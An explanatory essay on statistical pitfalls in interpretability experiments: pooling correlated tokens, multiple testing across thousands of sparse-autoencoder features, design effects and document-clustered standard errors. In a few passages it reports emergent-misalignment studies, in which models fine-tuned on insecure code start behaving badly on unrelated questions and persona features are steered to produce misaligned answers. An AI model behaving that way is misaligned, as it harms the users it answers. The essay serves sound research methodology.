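# Statistical inference for interpretability experiments with correlated tokens and thousands of features

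## Interpretability experiments and how their uncertainty is understated

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network while it processes an input. A typical study of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, runs the model on a body of text, records its internal state and reports that some component responds to a topic, a tone or a type of behaviour. Such a report is a statistical claim because it generalises from the text studied to text in general. The finding therefore needs an error bar, and readers also need to know how many components the researcher tried before choosing this one. Published analyses often omit one of these and sometimes both, which makes the finding look more certain than it is.

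### From text to features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Cat" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it with information from earlier tokens. The list at a given layer is the token's activation, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The word "bank" has a different activation after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans.

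A single entry in that list seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe its two halves in *Gemma Scope 2*. An encoder converts the activation into a much longer list of weights, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each weight by its own fixed direction and adds up the results, and training pushes that sum towards the original activation. Each learned unit is called a feature (or, in many papers, a latent), and the whole set is called the dictionary. A feature fires on a token when its weight there is above zero. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the phrase "I like cats" makes a feature for words related to cats fire.

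The public dictionaries from McDougall and colleagues range from about 16,000 features to a million. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 2.1 million features, only 64 of which fire on any one token.

Another common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a newspaper headline had run on the front page. The probes used only the model's activation at the last token.

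Ablation means removing a feature's contribution while the model runs, to see how the output changes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prompted Google's Gemma-2-9B with "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". Ablating the feature that their discovery method had ranked 23rd for the task raised this to 0.403, while ablating the top-ranked feature changed almost nothing. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it proves little alone, but it shows that a feature can correlate with a behaviour without having much effect on it.

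### An example with 500 documents

The calculations from here on use an invented experiment. A researcher has 500 documents of 200 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in all. 250 documents are labelled, say as customer complaints, and 250 are not. The researcher tests each of the dictionary's 24,576 features to see whether it fires more often in the labelled documents.

The dictionary size matches that of a public GPT-2 small dictionary, which has 24,576 features according to Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page. Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small SAEs* page says it was trained with 32 features for each of the model's 768 dimensions.

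We can measure how often a feature fires by its firing frequency, which *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) defines as the share of tokens in a stretch of text on which the feature's activation is above zero. A feature that fires on 6 of a document's 200 tokens has a firing frequency of 3% in that document.

### Population, standard error and p-value

The population is everything the claim is about. Here it might be all the letters that customers send to the company, of which the researcher holds 500. The estimand is the population quantity that the experiment is meant to estimate. For one feature in the example, it is the average firing frequency over all labelled documents in the population, minus the average over all unlabelled ones. For an ablation experiment, it is the average change in the model's output when the researcher removes the feature. As the Turkish example suggests, even a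 precise estimate of the first quantity does not establish the second.

Suppose a coin lands heads 56 times in 100 tosses. The estimate of its long-run share of heads is 56%. The standard error is the typical amount by which such an estimate would differ from the true share if someone repeated the experiment many times. For an average of n independent observations, it equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single observation. For this coin it is about 5 percentage points, and four times as many tosses would halve it.

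A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 46% to 66%. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value, although intervals still lead to fewer mistakes than significance tests alone.

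The null hypothesis is the possibility that the test tries to rule out, in this case that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A fair coin lands six or more heads away from an even split in about 27% of runs of 100 tosses, so p is 0.27, which is no reason to suspect that the coin is unfair. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Significance in this sense has little to do with importance. With enough text, the difference between a feature firing on 3.0% of tokens in one group and 3.1% in the other will be significant.

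### Pool and rank

The usual analysis takes a few lines of code. The researcher runs the model over all the documents, stores every feature's activation at every token, and puts the tokens from labelled documents in one pool and the rest in another. The researcher then scores each feature, for example by the difference in firing rate between the pools or a test statistic for that difference, and reports the few features with the highest scores, usually with some passages on which they fire.

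According to Guo and colleagues, practitioners use this kind of ranking to find the features behind a behaviour, based on correlations, differences between class means or one test per feature. Kantamneni and colleagues keep the features whose average activation differs most between two classes of prompt, but they use only each prompt's last token, so they don't pool across tokens. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) take each feature's maximum activation over a whole text, rank every feature by the standardised difference between reasoning and non-reasoning texts, and keep the top 100.

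Wang and colleagues pooled tokens in their study of emergent misalignment, in which a model given extra training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. They averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens of 44 test prompts, before and after the extra training, and ranked the 2.1 million features by how much the average had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and kept the 10 that most strongly produced bad behaviour.

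Ranking features does little harm when it only produces a shortlist that a different kind of experiment then tests. It becomes a problem when the score that put a feature on the shortlist is also used as the evidence for that feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, classes a correlation observed on the training data as weak evidence even for the modest claim that a feature predicts something. It classes performance on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline, as moderate evidence.

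### Tokens are not separate observations

If each toss in the earlier coin example were recorded four times, the data would show 224 heads in 400 rows. The estimate would still be 56%, but the formula s/√n would give a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 5, and the p-value would drop from 0.27 to about 0.02. The result would appear statistically significant without any new tosses.

Pooling tokens has a milder version of the same effect. The tokens in a document share a subject and an author, and each activation depends partly on the tokens before it. The cat feature may fire twenty times in a letter about a cat, but those firings are evidence about a single letter. The chance variation that matters comes from which letters were sampled, and there were 500 such draws, not 100,000. Because every document in the example has the same length, pooling gives the same estimate as averaging document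 by document, but the standard error is too small.

Biologists call this pseudoreplication. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, define it as having more data points than genuine replicates and analysing them all as if they were independent. The closest parallel to the example comes from neuroscience. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* describes comparing normal and genetically altered animals by measuring many synaptic terminals on each neuron. All the terminals on one neuron have the same genotype, just as all the tokens in one document have the same label, and ignoring the grouping produces too many false positives.

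Neuroscientists knew about pseudoreplication but still committed it. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers, and suspected it in another 36%.

Some interpretability work handles this well. For his main comparisons in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) drew 50 answers to each of 8 standard questions, or 400 answers per model. He used the prompt as his unit of inference because answers to the same prompt resemble each other, and counting them separately would inflate the sample size.

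To avoid understating uncertainty, a researcher needs to find out what the independent unit is and how strongly the observations within it depend on each other. The researcher can then use that dependence to calculate the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate.

### The largest of 24,576 scores

The other fault is reporting only the most extreme of many results, which misleads even when tokens are counted correctly. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, on average about one of them will get ten heads. Each person's p-value is correct, but someone who hears only about the person with ten heads will wrongly conclude that the coin is biased.

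If the researcher in the 500-document example had assigned the labels at random, no feature would have any real connection to them. Some of the 24,576 would still fire more in the labelled half, and the top of the sorted list would look impressive. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) writes that a researcher who looks for sentiment features in a dictionary of 32,000 without correcting for the number of tests might find hundreds, most of them possibly false. Whether most are false depends on how many features have a true connection to the label. That could be many, because complaints differ from other letters in vocabulary, sentence length and much else. Either way, his criticism of the field's habits stands. He lists picking features that look interpretable, setting arbitrary thresholds and reporting correlations without accounting for the number of comparisons.

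In 2009, neuroscience researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the fish's brain that predicted the photographs' emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes the error to a missing correction for multiple comparisons.

Searching through many features also exaggerates the effects that are real. A feature ranks near the top partly because of its real effect and partly because of chance variation in the sample, so its score will usually be higher than it would be in a fresh sample. The researcher therefore has to decide which error rate to control across all the tests, such as the false discovery rate, and how to measure the selected features without this selection bias.

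### Why each fault needs its own repair

Suppose the researcher corrects the standard errors and treats the document as the unit of analysis. Each test then has its nominal error rate, so a feature unrelated to the label comes out significant 5% of the time, which can still produce many false discoveries across 24,576 tests. Adding documents doesn't lower that rate; it only makes the false discoveries smaller in magnitude. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this multiple-testing problem in a network with random weights. The analysts averaged over the tokens of each sentence, which ruled out pooling as the cause, but tests uncorrected for multiple comparisons still found significant correlations with sentiment.

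Correcting for many tests does not fix the error from pooling tokens. Standard corrections take a list of p-values and change the significance threshold. They rely on each p-value being correct, and they do not account for 200 tokens coming from one letter. Longer documents worsen the problem because they add tokens to the formula faster than they add information.

The faults also compound each other, because pooling shrinks some features' standard errors more than others'. A feature for commas fires at a similar rate in most documents, so its standard error may be only slightly too small. The cat feature is silent in nearly all documents and fires repeatedly in a few. If three of those few happen to carry the label, the pooled test counts dozens of firings as independent evidence and gives a very large score. Ranking by that score puts features like the cat feature at the top. The ranking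 is then wrong as well as the error bars, and applying a stricter threshold afterwards may remove the comma feature and keep the cat feature.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) addresses dependence and multiple testing separately. It studies attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Because heads in the same layer share inputs, the main test shuffles labels only within layers, which preserves the grouping. The paper then corrects for multiple tests across its four models.

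## Finding the independent unit and measuring how strongly tokens depend on each other

A simple way to find the independent unit is to imagine someone else repeating the experiment. They would probably keep the same model and dictionary but would need new data. In the 500-document example, they would ask the company for another 500 letters rather than draw new tokens from the old ones, so the independent unit is the document.

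Most experiments have more levels than this. A researcher might write a few templates for a few tasks, generate prompts from the templates, collect several responses to each prompt, and store activations at every token of each response.

| Level | What observations at this level share | When it is the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One position in one text | Only if every token comes from a different text |
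| Response | Everything the model has already written in that answer | The claim is about how the model answers one particular prompt |
| Prompt | Topic, difficulty and wording | The claim is about prompts of this kind |
| Template | The problem behind the wording | The claim is about problems of this kind |
| Document | Author and subject | The claim is about texts of this kind |
| Task | What the model has to do | The claim is about tasks in general |

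The independent unit therefore depends on the claim as well as the data. Fifty responses to a single prompt are fifty observations of how the model answers that prompt, but only one observation of how it answers prompts of that kind. Supporting a claim that one type of probe generally outperforms another requires many tasks, such as the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues used.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all. For four of the prompts, at least one response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The rate per response matters too, because users receive responses, but it can't be calculated because the card doesn't report how many responses scored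 that way. Kaur also counts a hundred attacks by one expert as a single trial if the expert chooses each attack in light of the last. A second trial would need a fresh start with a different operator or random seed.

Levels are not always nested. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats each independently started session with a model as the experimental unit. In this design, every session may answer the same list of questions, so the question is a second source of variation, crossed with session. Running more sessions improves the estimate for those questions but gives no information about other questions.

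Templates are easy to overlook because the prompts generated from them look different. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark took 100 school mathematics problems and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, which gave 5,000 questions. The GSM-Symbolic paper found that 25 models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and suggested that the models had limited logical reasoning ability. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of those models, allowing each template its own baseline difficulty and calculating uncertainty by resampling whole templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy.

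That result doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, since 100 templates can reveal only fairly large changes. It does mean that the figure of 5,000 questions overstated the evidence. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every model answered questions from the same 100 templates.

### Clark's argument about language materials

This problem also arose in psychology, where Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that researchers were wrongly treating the words in their experiments as if they were the whole language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his argument using a thought experiment that Clark took from Edmund Coleman.

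Suppose that people perform a task, such as spelling, equally well on nouns and verbs. One experimenter draws a random list of nouns and a random list of verbs, tests many people on them, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another experimenter draws different lists and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but by chance the first drew easy nouns and the second drew easy verbs. Testing more people on the same lists would make both results more significant, and repeating either experiment with the same lists would appear to confirm its result.

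Both experimenters treated a random effect as fixed. A fixed effect is constant across the population to which the researcher wants to generalise, while a random effect varies across it. The experimenters allowed for variation between people but not between words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the false positive rate was at least ten times the intended one. A test with a nominal rate of 5% would then have an actual rate of at least 50%.

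In an interpretability study, documents or prompts correspond to the words, and tokens or sampled responses correspond to the people. Sampling 1,000 responses to each of eight prompts gives a very precise average for those eight prompts but little information about a ninth.

Language models may be more sensitive to such choices than people are. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in random lists of "mango" and "peach". With lists of 20 items, the model was right in 48.2% of 500 trials. Rewording the question raised this to 76.2%, and replacing the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. The usual margin of error for 500 trials, about 4 percentage points, covers only variation between lists of the same kind. GPT-4 is an old model and these figures don't show how well current models count, but the margin of error would be just as misleading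 for a newer model that was equally sensitive to wording.

A researcher who samples only one response per prompt can't tell whether two responses differ because of the prompts or because the model's responses vary even when the prompt is the same. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that single samples can make a prompt's wording seem to matter more than it does, and uses repeated sampling to separate the two sources of variation.

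Clark's critics reasonably replied that his criticism applies when researchers draw separate random items for each condition, but that careful researchers match their items or use the same ones in every condition, which greatly reduces the bias (Raaijmakers and colleagues, summarised in Schuurman, 2011). Forster and Dickinson also found that Clark's proposed test, min F′, was very conservative when items varied little. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, argues for multilevel models, which estimate the variation between people and between items together. Długosz and colleagues used such a model for their templates.

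The reply also applies well to ablation experiments. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a feature, which cancels out the prompt's difficulty. But removing the feature may have a large effect on some prompts and none on others, and this variation does not cancel. The prompt is still the unit, although each one now contributes a less noisy difference. The 500-document example has no such pairing, because the same letter cannot be both a complaint and a non-complaint.

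### Clusters in the persona-subspace study

Nadaf's study of emergent misalignment shows how much the choice of unit can change the sample size. He defines a cluster as one distinct prompt, its paraphrases, and every answer the model gives to any of them. A paraphrase belongs in the same cluster because a reworded question keeps its topic and difficulty.

One of his test sets has 5,200 scored answers to only 8 questions. The 2,100 answers in his main intervention experiments reduce to 83 clusters, and another 670 reduce to 52. Counting the answers as independent would have overstated these sample sizes by factors of about 650, 25 and 13. The estimates would have stayed the same, so they would not have alerted a reader to the error.

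Even 8 may be too high for the smallest set. No model gave a misaligned answer to three of the questions, and a single question dominated the results for every model.

His rule for forming clusters varies with the test set. In one set he removes the suffix that marks repeats from each prompt's identifier, and in another he uses an identifier assigned in advance. In a third he filters out prompts close to the training topics, then matches the rest by their text. These rules produce different kinds of unit, so the cluster counts can't be added together, and readers of a paper that reports "83 clusters" need to know which rule produced them.

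Nadaf also reports departing from his own convention in a set of experiments on removing the misaligned behaviour, where he analysed 195 rows from only 75 prompts. Treating rows as independent, he could detect effects as small as 0.335 standard deviations, so he could conclude that a certain effect, if it existed, was smaller than 0.4. If the rows for each prompt were perfect copies, the smallest detectable effect would be about 1.6 times larger, or 0.54, which is above the 0.4 bound. He accepts that the bound may not hold at the level of prompts and claims only that he found no significant effect.

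Results can also vary between training runs. Someone repeating a fine-tuning experiment would train the models again and might get a different result on the same questions. Nadaf therefore adds an estimate of the variance between training runs when he subtracts one separately trained model from another. Similarly, a claim about sparse autoencoders in general would need several dictionaries, whereas the 500-document example is about a single dictionary that a replication would reuse.

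### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Knowing the unit still leaves open how much the observations inside it repeat each other. One can think of a feature's value at a given token as the sum of an overall average, a deviation that all tokens in the document share, and a deviation that belongs to that token alone. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from the shared part:

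ρ = variance between documents / (variance between documents + variance within documents)

ρ is also the correlation between two tokens picked at random from the same document. If ρ is 0, two tokens from one document are no more alike than tokens from two different documents. If ρ is 1, every token in a document has the same value, so the tokens after the first add no information.

The effect on the standard error follows from adding up variances. Suppose that each document has m tokens and that a single token has variance σ². The sum over one document contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², which together make mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Different documents are independent, so their variances simply add. With n tokens in total:

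variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is what the usual formula gives for independent tokens, and the part inside is the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and the standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

In the 500-document example, m is 200. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 9,100 independent ones, and standard errors grow 3.3-fold. The standard error of the difference between labelled and unlabelled letters also grows 3.3-fold, because the design effect inflates the variance of both averages. A feature whose difference seemed to be five standard errors from zero, with a p-value below one in a million, is really about 1.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.13.

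Even a small correlation of 0.05 between pairs of tokens matters when each token is correlated with 199 others. The effect is weaker in smaller clusters. Kaur calculates that with ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for prompts in families of 10 and 3.4 for prompts in families of 25.

The formula also implies that a document, however long, is never worth more than 1/ρ independent tokens, which is 20 if ρ is 0.05. A letter of 200 tokens is already worth 18.3, and a letter of 2,000 tokens would be worth 19.8. A researcher who kept only every tenth token would still have an effective sample of about 5,100, more than half of what all 100,000 tokens provide. Using the same computation on 5,000 letters of 20 tokens each would raise the effective sample to about 51,000. These comparisons hold ρ constant, which is only roughly right, since neighbouring tokens are usually more alike than distant ones.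 But collecting more documents before collecting longer ones is still fairly safe advice.

Real documents differ in length, which increases the design effect. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) replaces m with the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths, a correction he traces to Moulton's 1986 work on regression and to earlier work. If half the letters had 100 tokens and half had 300, the average would still be 200, but the corrected m would be 250 and the design effect 13.45. The correction assumes that length is unrelated to how often the feature fires. If the feature fires at different rates in long and short letters, averaging over tokens and averaging over letters estimate different quantities, and the researcher has to choose which one to estimate.

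The effective sample size equals the number of clusters only if ρ is 1. If ρ were 0.1, Nadaf's 5,200 answers to 8 questions would carry about as much information as 79 independent answers. Averaging the answers to each question and then comparing the eight averages keeps this information, because averages of many answers vary less than single answers do. But eight questions are too few to reliably estimate how much the averages vary.

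The effective sample size cannot replace n in every formula. Kaur points out that exact intervals for a proportion require a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modeling the clustered data instead.

### Labels that vary within a document

In the running example, every token of a letter has the same label. Other experiments label each token individually, for instance by whether it falls inside a quotation. Clustering is then less of a problem, because much of the comparison is between tokens in the same document.

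To see why, suppose one letter makes a feature fire unusually often throughout. If the whole letter has one label, the excess counts entirely towards that label. If half of the letter's tokens are labelled and half are not, the excess raises both averages and largely cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. With documents of equal length, the factor becomes

1 + (m − 1) × ρ(label) × ρ(feature)

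where ρ(label) is the intraclass correlation of the label and ρ(feature) is that of the feature after removing the label's effect. Economists call this the Moulton factor. When the label is constant within each document, ρ(label) is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary design effect of 10.95. When ρ(label) is 0.1, the factor is only about 2. If labels fall on tokens without any regard to documents, ρ(label) is close to 0 and the usual standard error is about right. If every letter has exactly the same share of labelled tokens, ρ(label) is slightly negative and the factor is 0.95, so the usual standard error is a little too wide.

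Relying on the last two cases would be risky. The formula assumes that the label has the same effect in every document and that any two tokens in a document are equally correlated. A feature might respond to quotations in some letters but not in others, which adds variation between letters that the formula leaves out. Quotations also come in runs, so tokens with the same label tend to be neighbours and to be more strongly correlated than a typical pair. Standard errors clustered by document allow for both problems.

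### How strongly activations depend on each other

The value of 0.05 was an assumption. There is good evidence that activations within a text depend on each other, but most of it is not expressed as an intraclass correlation.

One experiment used the responses of R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to 50 questions from the MMLU benchmark. A logistic regression classifier received the layer-10 activation of a single token and had to identify which of the 50 responses the token came from. The classifier trained on some tokens from each response and was tested on others. It was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. A random forest reached 65%.

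So nearly every activation can be traced to the response it came from. This can mislead a researcher who trains a probe on individual tokens to predict whether the model's final answer will be correct. All the tokens in a response have the same label, so unless the researcher splits the data by response, the probe could do well by recognising the response and using the label it learned for that response. The experiment is less informative about any particular feature, because a classifier can combine slight differences across the whole activation. A response could be easy to recognise even if ρ were small for every feature in the dictionary.

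In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected each token's activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it, and found that 500 tokens of context explained up to 80% of the variance. A space with that many directions would capture some variance by chance, so not all of the 80% is evidence of shared content. They also found that the correlation between tokens a given distance apart changed with their position in the text, so using a single ρ for all pairs of tokens is a simplification. Noonan shows that the design effect still works if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs in a document, but a value estimated on documents of 200 tokens may be wrong for documents of 2,000.

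Standard sparse autoencoders do not model this dependence. Their training objective adds up each token's reconstruction error and a penalty for using too many features, with no term connecting different tokens. Lubana and colleagues prove that minimising such an objective amounts to finding the most probable feature values under a prior that treats them as independent and identically distributed across tokens. This assumption does not make the resulting feature values independent across tokens. The encoder processes each activation separately, but the activations are correlated, so its outputs will generally be correlated too.

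Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this for individual features. When a feature fires, the model's activation points more strongly than average in that feature's direction. They measured what fraction of this increase remained a given number of tokens later, and compared natural documents with shuffled texts made by joining sentences from different documents. In both language models they studied, the increase lasted longer in the natural documents. The shuffled texts kept each sentence intact, so the difference must come from what sentences in one document have in common.

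A feature's past activations also improved the reconstruction of later tokens when they came from the true preceding text, but not when they came from shuffled documents. Both results concern activation along the feature's direction, which can stay raised while the feature is not firing. The ρ for a feature's firing frequency might therefore be lower than the persistence along its direction suggests.

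### Why each feature needs its own estimate

Luo and colleagues found that persistence differed widely between features. They then trained a new type of autoencoder that learns how long each feature should last. Most of its features were short-lived, but a small number were very persistent. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) found a related split between features for meaning and features for grammar. They trained one group of features to behave similarly on neighbouring tokens. When they plotted feature activations on exam questions, tokens clustered by question for this group, but mainly by part of speech for a more conventional autoencoder.

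This suggests that many features in ordinary dictionaries have a low ρ, because they track parts of speech, which recur in every document. The features that interest safety researchers, such as those for a topic, a tone or a persona, are more likely to persist across tokens. Dictionaries trained for temporal consistency should also have higher values of ρ, because the training encourages similar activations on neighbouring tokens.

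Three invented features show how much the design effect can vary in the 500-document example. The comma feature fires on 5% of tokens on average, and its underlying rate varies between letters with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The cat feature fires on 10% of the tokens in 2% of the letters and nowhere else. The French feature fires on 60% of the tokens in the 10% of letters that are in French. When a feature is recorded only as firing or not firing, ρ is the variance of the underlying rates across letters divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall firing frequency.

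| Feature | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Growth in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.002 | 1.4 | 70,000 | 1.2-fold |
| Cat | 0.098 | 20.5 | 4,900 | 4.5-fold |
| French | 0.57 | 115 | 870 | 10.7-fold |

Applying a single design effect of 10.95 to the whole dictionary would make the comma feature's standard error almost three times too large and the French feature's more than three times too small. Ranking by score would then favour features like the French one.

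The cat feature also shows that an effective sample size can be falsely reassuring. The feature fires on about 200 tokens, all from 10 letters. Treating these tokens as independent gives a standard error of about 7% of the firing frequency, but the correct figure is 32%, the relative error expected from a count of 10. With so few letters, the estimate of ρ is also unreliable.

To estimate the design effect, the researcher calculates the feature's firing frequency in each letter, takes the variance of these frequencies, multiplies it by m and divides by p(1 − p). For the comma feature, the observed frequencies would have a standard deviation of about 1.84 percentage points, most of it from chance variation within letters, so the estimated design effect would be 200 × 0.0184² / 0.0475, or about 1.4. It is best to do this separately for labelled and unlabelled letters, because a real difference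 between the groups would otherwise count as variation between documents and inflate ρ.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a measure that comes close to this. For each feature, it is how often the feature fires in both of two neighbouring chunks from the same document, minus the same figure for pairs shuffled across documents. Dividing that difference by p(1 − p) would turn it into a correlation like ρ, though only for neighbouring chunks. The published measure is then averaged over features, which is sensible for describing a dictionary, but calculating standard errors requires the value for each feature.

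### Thresholds have their own design effect

The relevant correlation, ρ, also depends on which quantity the researcher measures. The same feature has separate values of ρ for its firing frequency (the share of tokens on which its activation exceeds zero), its average activation, and the share of tokens on which its activation exceeds some high value.

Noonan gives a simple case in which the difference is extreme. Scores between 0 and 1 come in pairs. In a random half of the pairs, the two scores are identical. In the other half they are mirror images, so that 0.95 goes with 0.05. Over all pairs, the two scores have zero correlation, so a researcher looking at average scores would see no sign of clustering. But when each score is classified by whether it is above 0.9, the identical pairs always agree, and most of the mirror-image pairs agree too, because both scores are usually below 0.9.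 The correlation between these yes-or-no results is 4/9, which increases the variance by 44%.

Something similar can happen in real data. Noonan scored 11,873 questions from the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD 2.0, grouped by the paragraph they were about. The intraclass correlation was effectively zero (−0.003) for the scores themselves, but 0.064 for whether a score was above the 90th percentile. Shuffling questions between paragraphs produced values above 0.007 only 5% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the 0.064.

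Noonan calls the resulting factor the exceedance design effect. It has the same form, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, but ρ is calculated from whether observations fall on the same side of the threshold. For a threshold fixed in advance, such as zero, this is the ordinary design effect applied to a yes-or-no variable. His new result concerns thresholds estimated from the data. For example, a researcher might set a monitoring probe to raise an alarm on the top 5% of scores in a reference sample. The share of future cases above that threshold will vary with the sample. Noonan proves that with many independent clusters, clustering multiplies the variance of this share by the exceedance design effect.

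He also measured the effect on CoNLL-2003, a collection of texts for training systems that recognise names. He scored 14,041 sentences from 946 documents, then repeatedly drew samples of whole documents totalling about 1,000 sentences and set a threshold from each sample. The variation between samples showed how many independent sentences would give as much information as each sample.

| Threshold | Correlation within documents | Effective sample size |
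|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.135 | 217 |
| 80th percentile | 0.083 | 326 |
| 90th percentile | 0.037 | 485 |
| 95th percentile | 0.027 | 621 |

The effective sample size of the same sentences was almost three times as large for the 95th percentile as for the median. Evidently documents differed in whether their sentences tended to score above or below average, while very high scores were spread more evenly across them. Other data may not show this pattern, since a few unusual documents could contain all the extreme values, as they do for the cat feature.

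The effective sample size is larger at the 95th percentile than at the median, but rare events are still harder to measure relative to their frequency. Of 621 independent sentences, only about 31 would be above the 95th-percentile threshold, compared with about 108 of 217 at the median. The standard error for the share of sentences above the threshold is then about 17% of that share at the 95th percentile and about 7% at the median. A probe that raises an alarm on one token in a thousand would need far more documents than either calculation suggests.

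## Standard errors clustered by document

A clustered standard error accounts for dependence without a separate estimate of ρ for every feature, because it uses how far each document as a whole departs from the overall average.

Suppose the data contain n tokens in G documents, and the researcher wants the average of some quantity, such as whether a feature fires (1) or doesn't (0). The error in the estimated average is the sum of all the tokens' deviations from the true average, divided by n. Adding up those deviations one document at a time gives G totals. The documents are independent, so the variances of their totals add. Each total is zero on average, so its variance is the expected value of its square. The true average is unknown, so the researcher uses residuals instead, which are the tokens' values minus the sample average:

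clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[sum over documents of (sum of the document's residuals)²]

The usual standard error formula squares each token's residual and then adds the squares. The clustered formula adds the residuals within each document before squaring, which introduces an extra product for every pair of tokens in the document. If a document's residuals tend to be high together or low together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the residuals are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the usual one. The dependence within a document can take any form, as long as different documents are independent. Each document's squared sum is a very poor estimate of that document's variance, so the method relies on the errors averaging out over many documents.

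### Six documents by hand

Suppose a feature fires on 18 of 60 tokens, and the tokens come from six documents of ten tokens each. At the overall rate of 0.30, the feature would fire three times in each document.

| Document | Firings | Sum of residuals | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 16 |

The squares add up to 64, and dividing the square root, 8, by 60 gives a standard error of 0.133. The residuals are slightly too small because the sample average is fitted to the same data, so the standard correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), here 6/5, which raises the standard error to 0.146. Treating the 60 tokens as independent gives √(0.3 × 0.7/60), or 0.059.

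The token-level 95% interval runs from 18% to 42%. With the document-level standard error and the usual multiplier of 1.96, it runs from 1% to 59%. But a standard error based on six squares is itself uncertain, so the t distribution with G − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom raises the multiplier to 2.57, which widens the interval to −8% to 68%. A firing rate can't be negative, so a symmetric interval is the wrong shape. The width is about right, though, because six documents provide very little information about the firing rate of a feature that is nearly silent in some and fires on most tokens in others.

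### Miller's error bars for evaluations

Clustered standard errors were routine in economics long before they entered language-model research, largely through Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller treated the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger hypothetical set. Many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, so he derived the formula above with passages as clusters.

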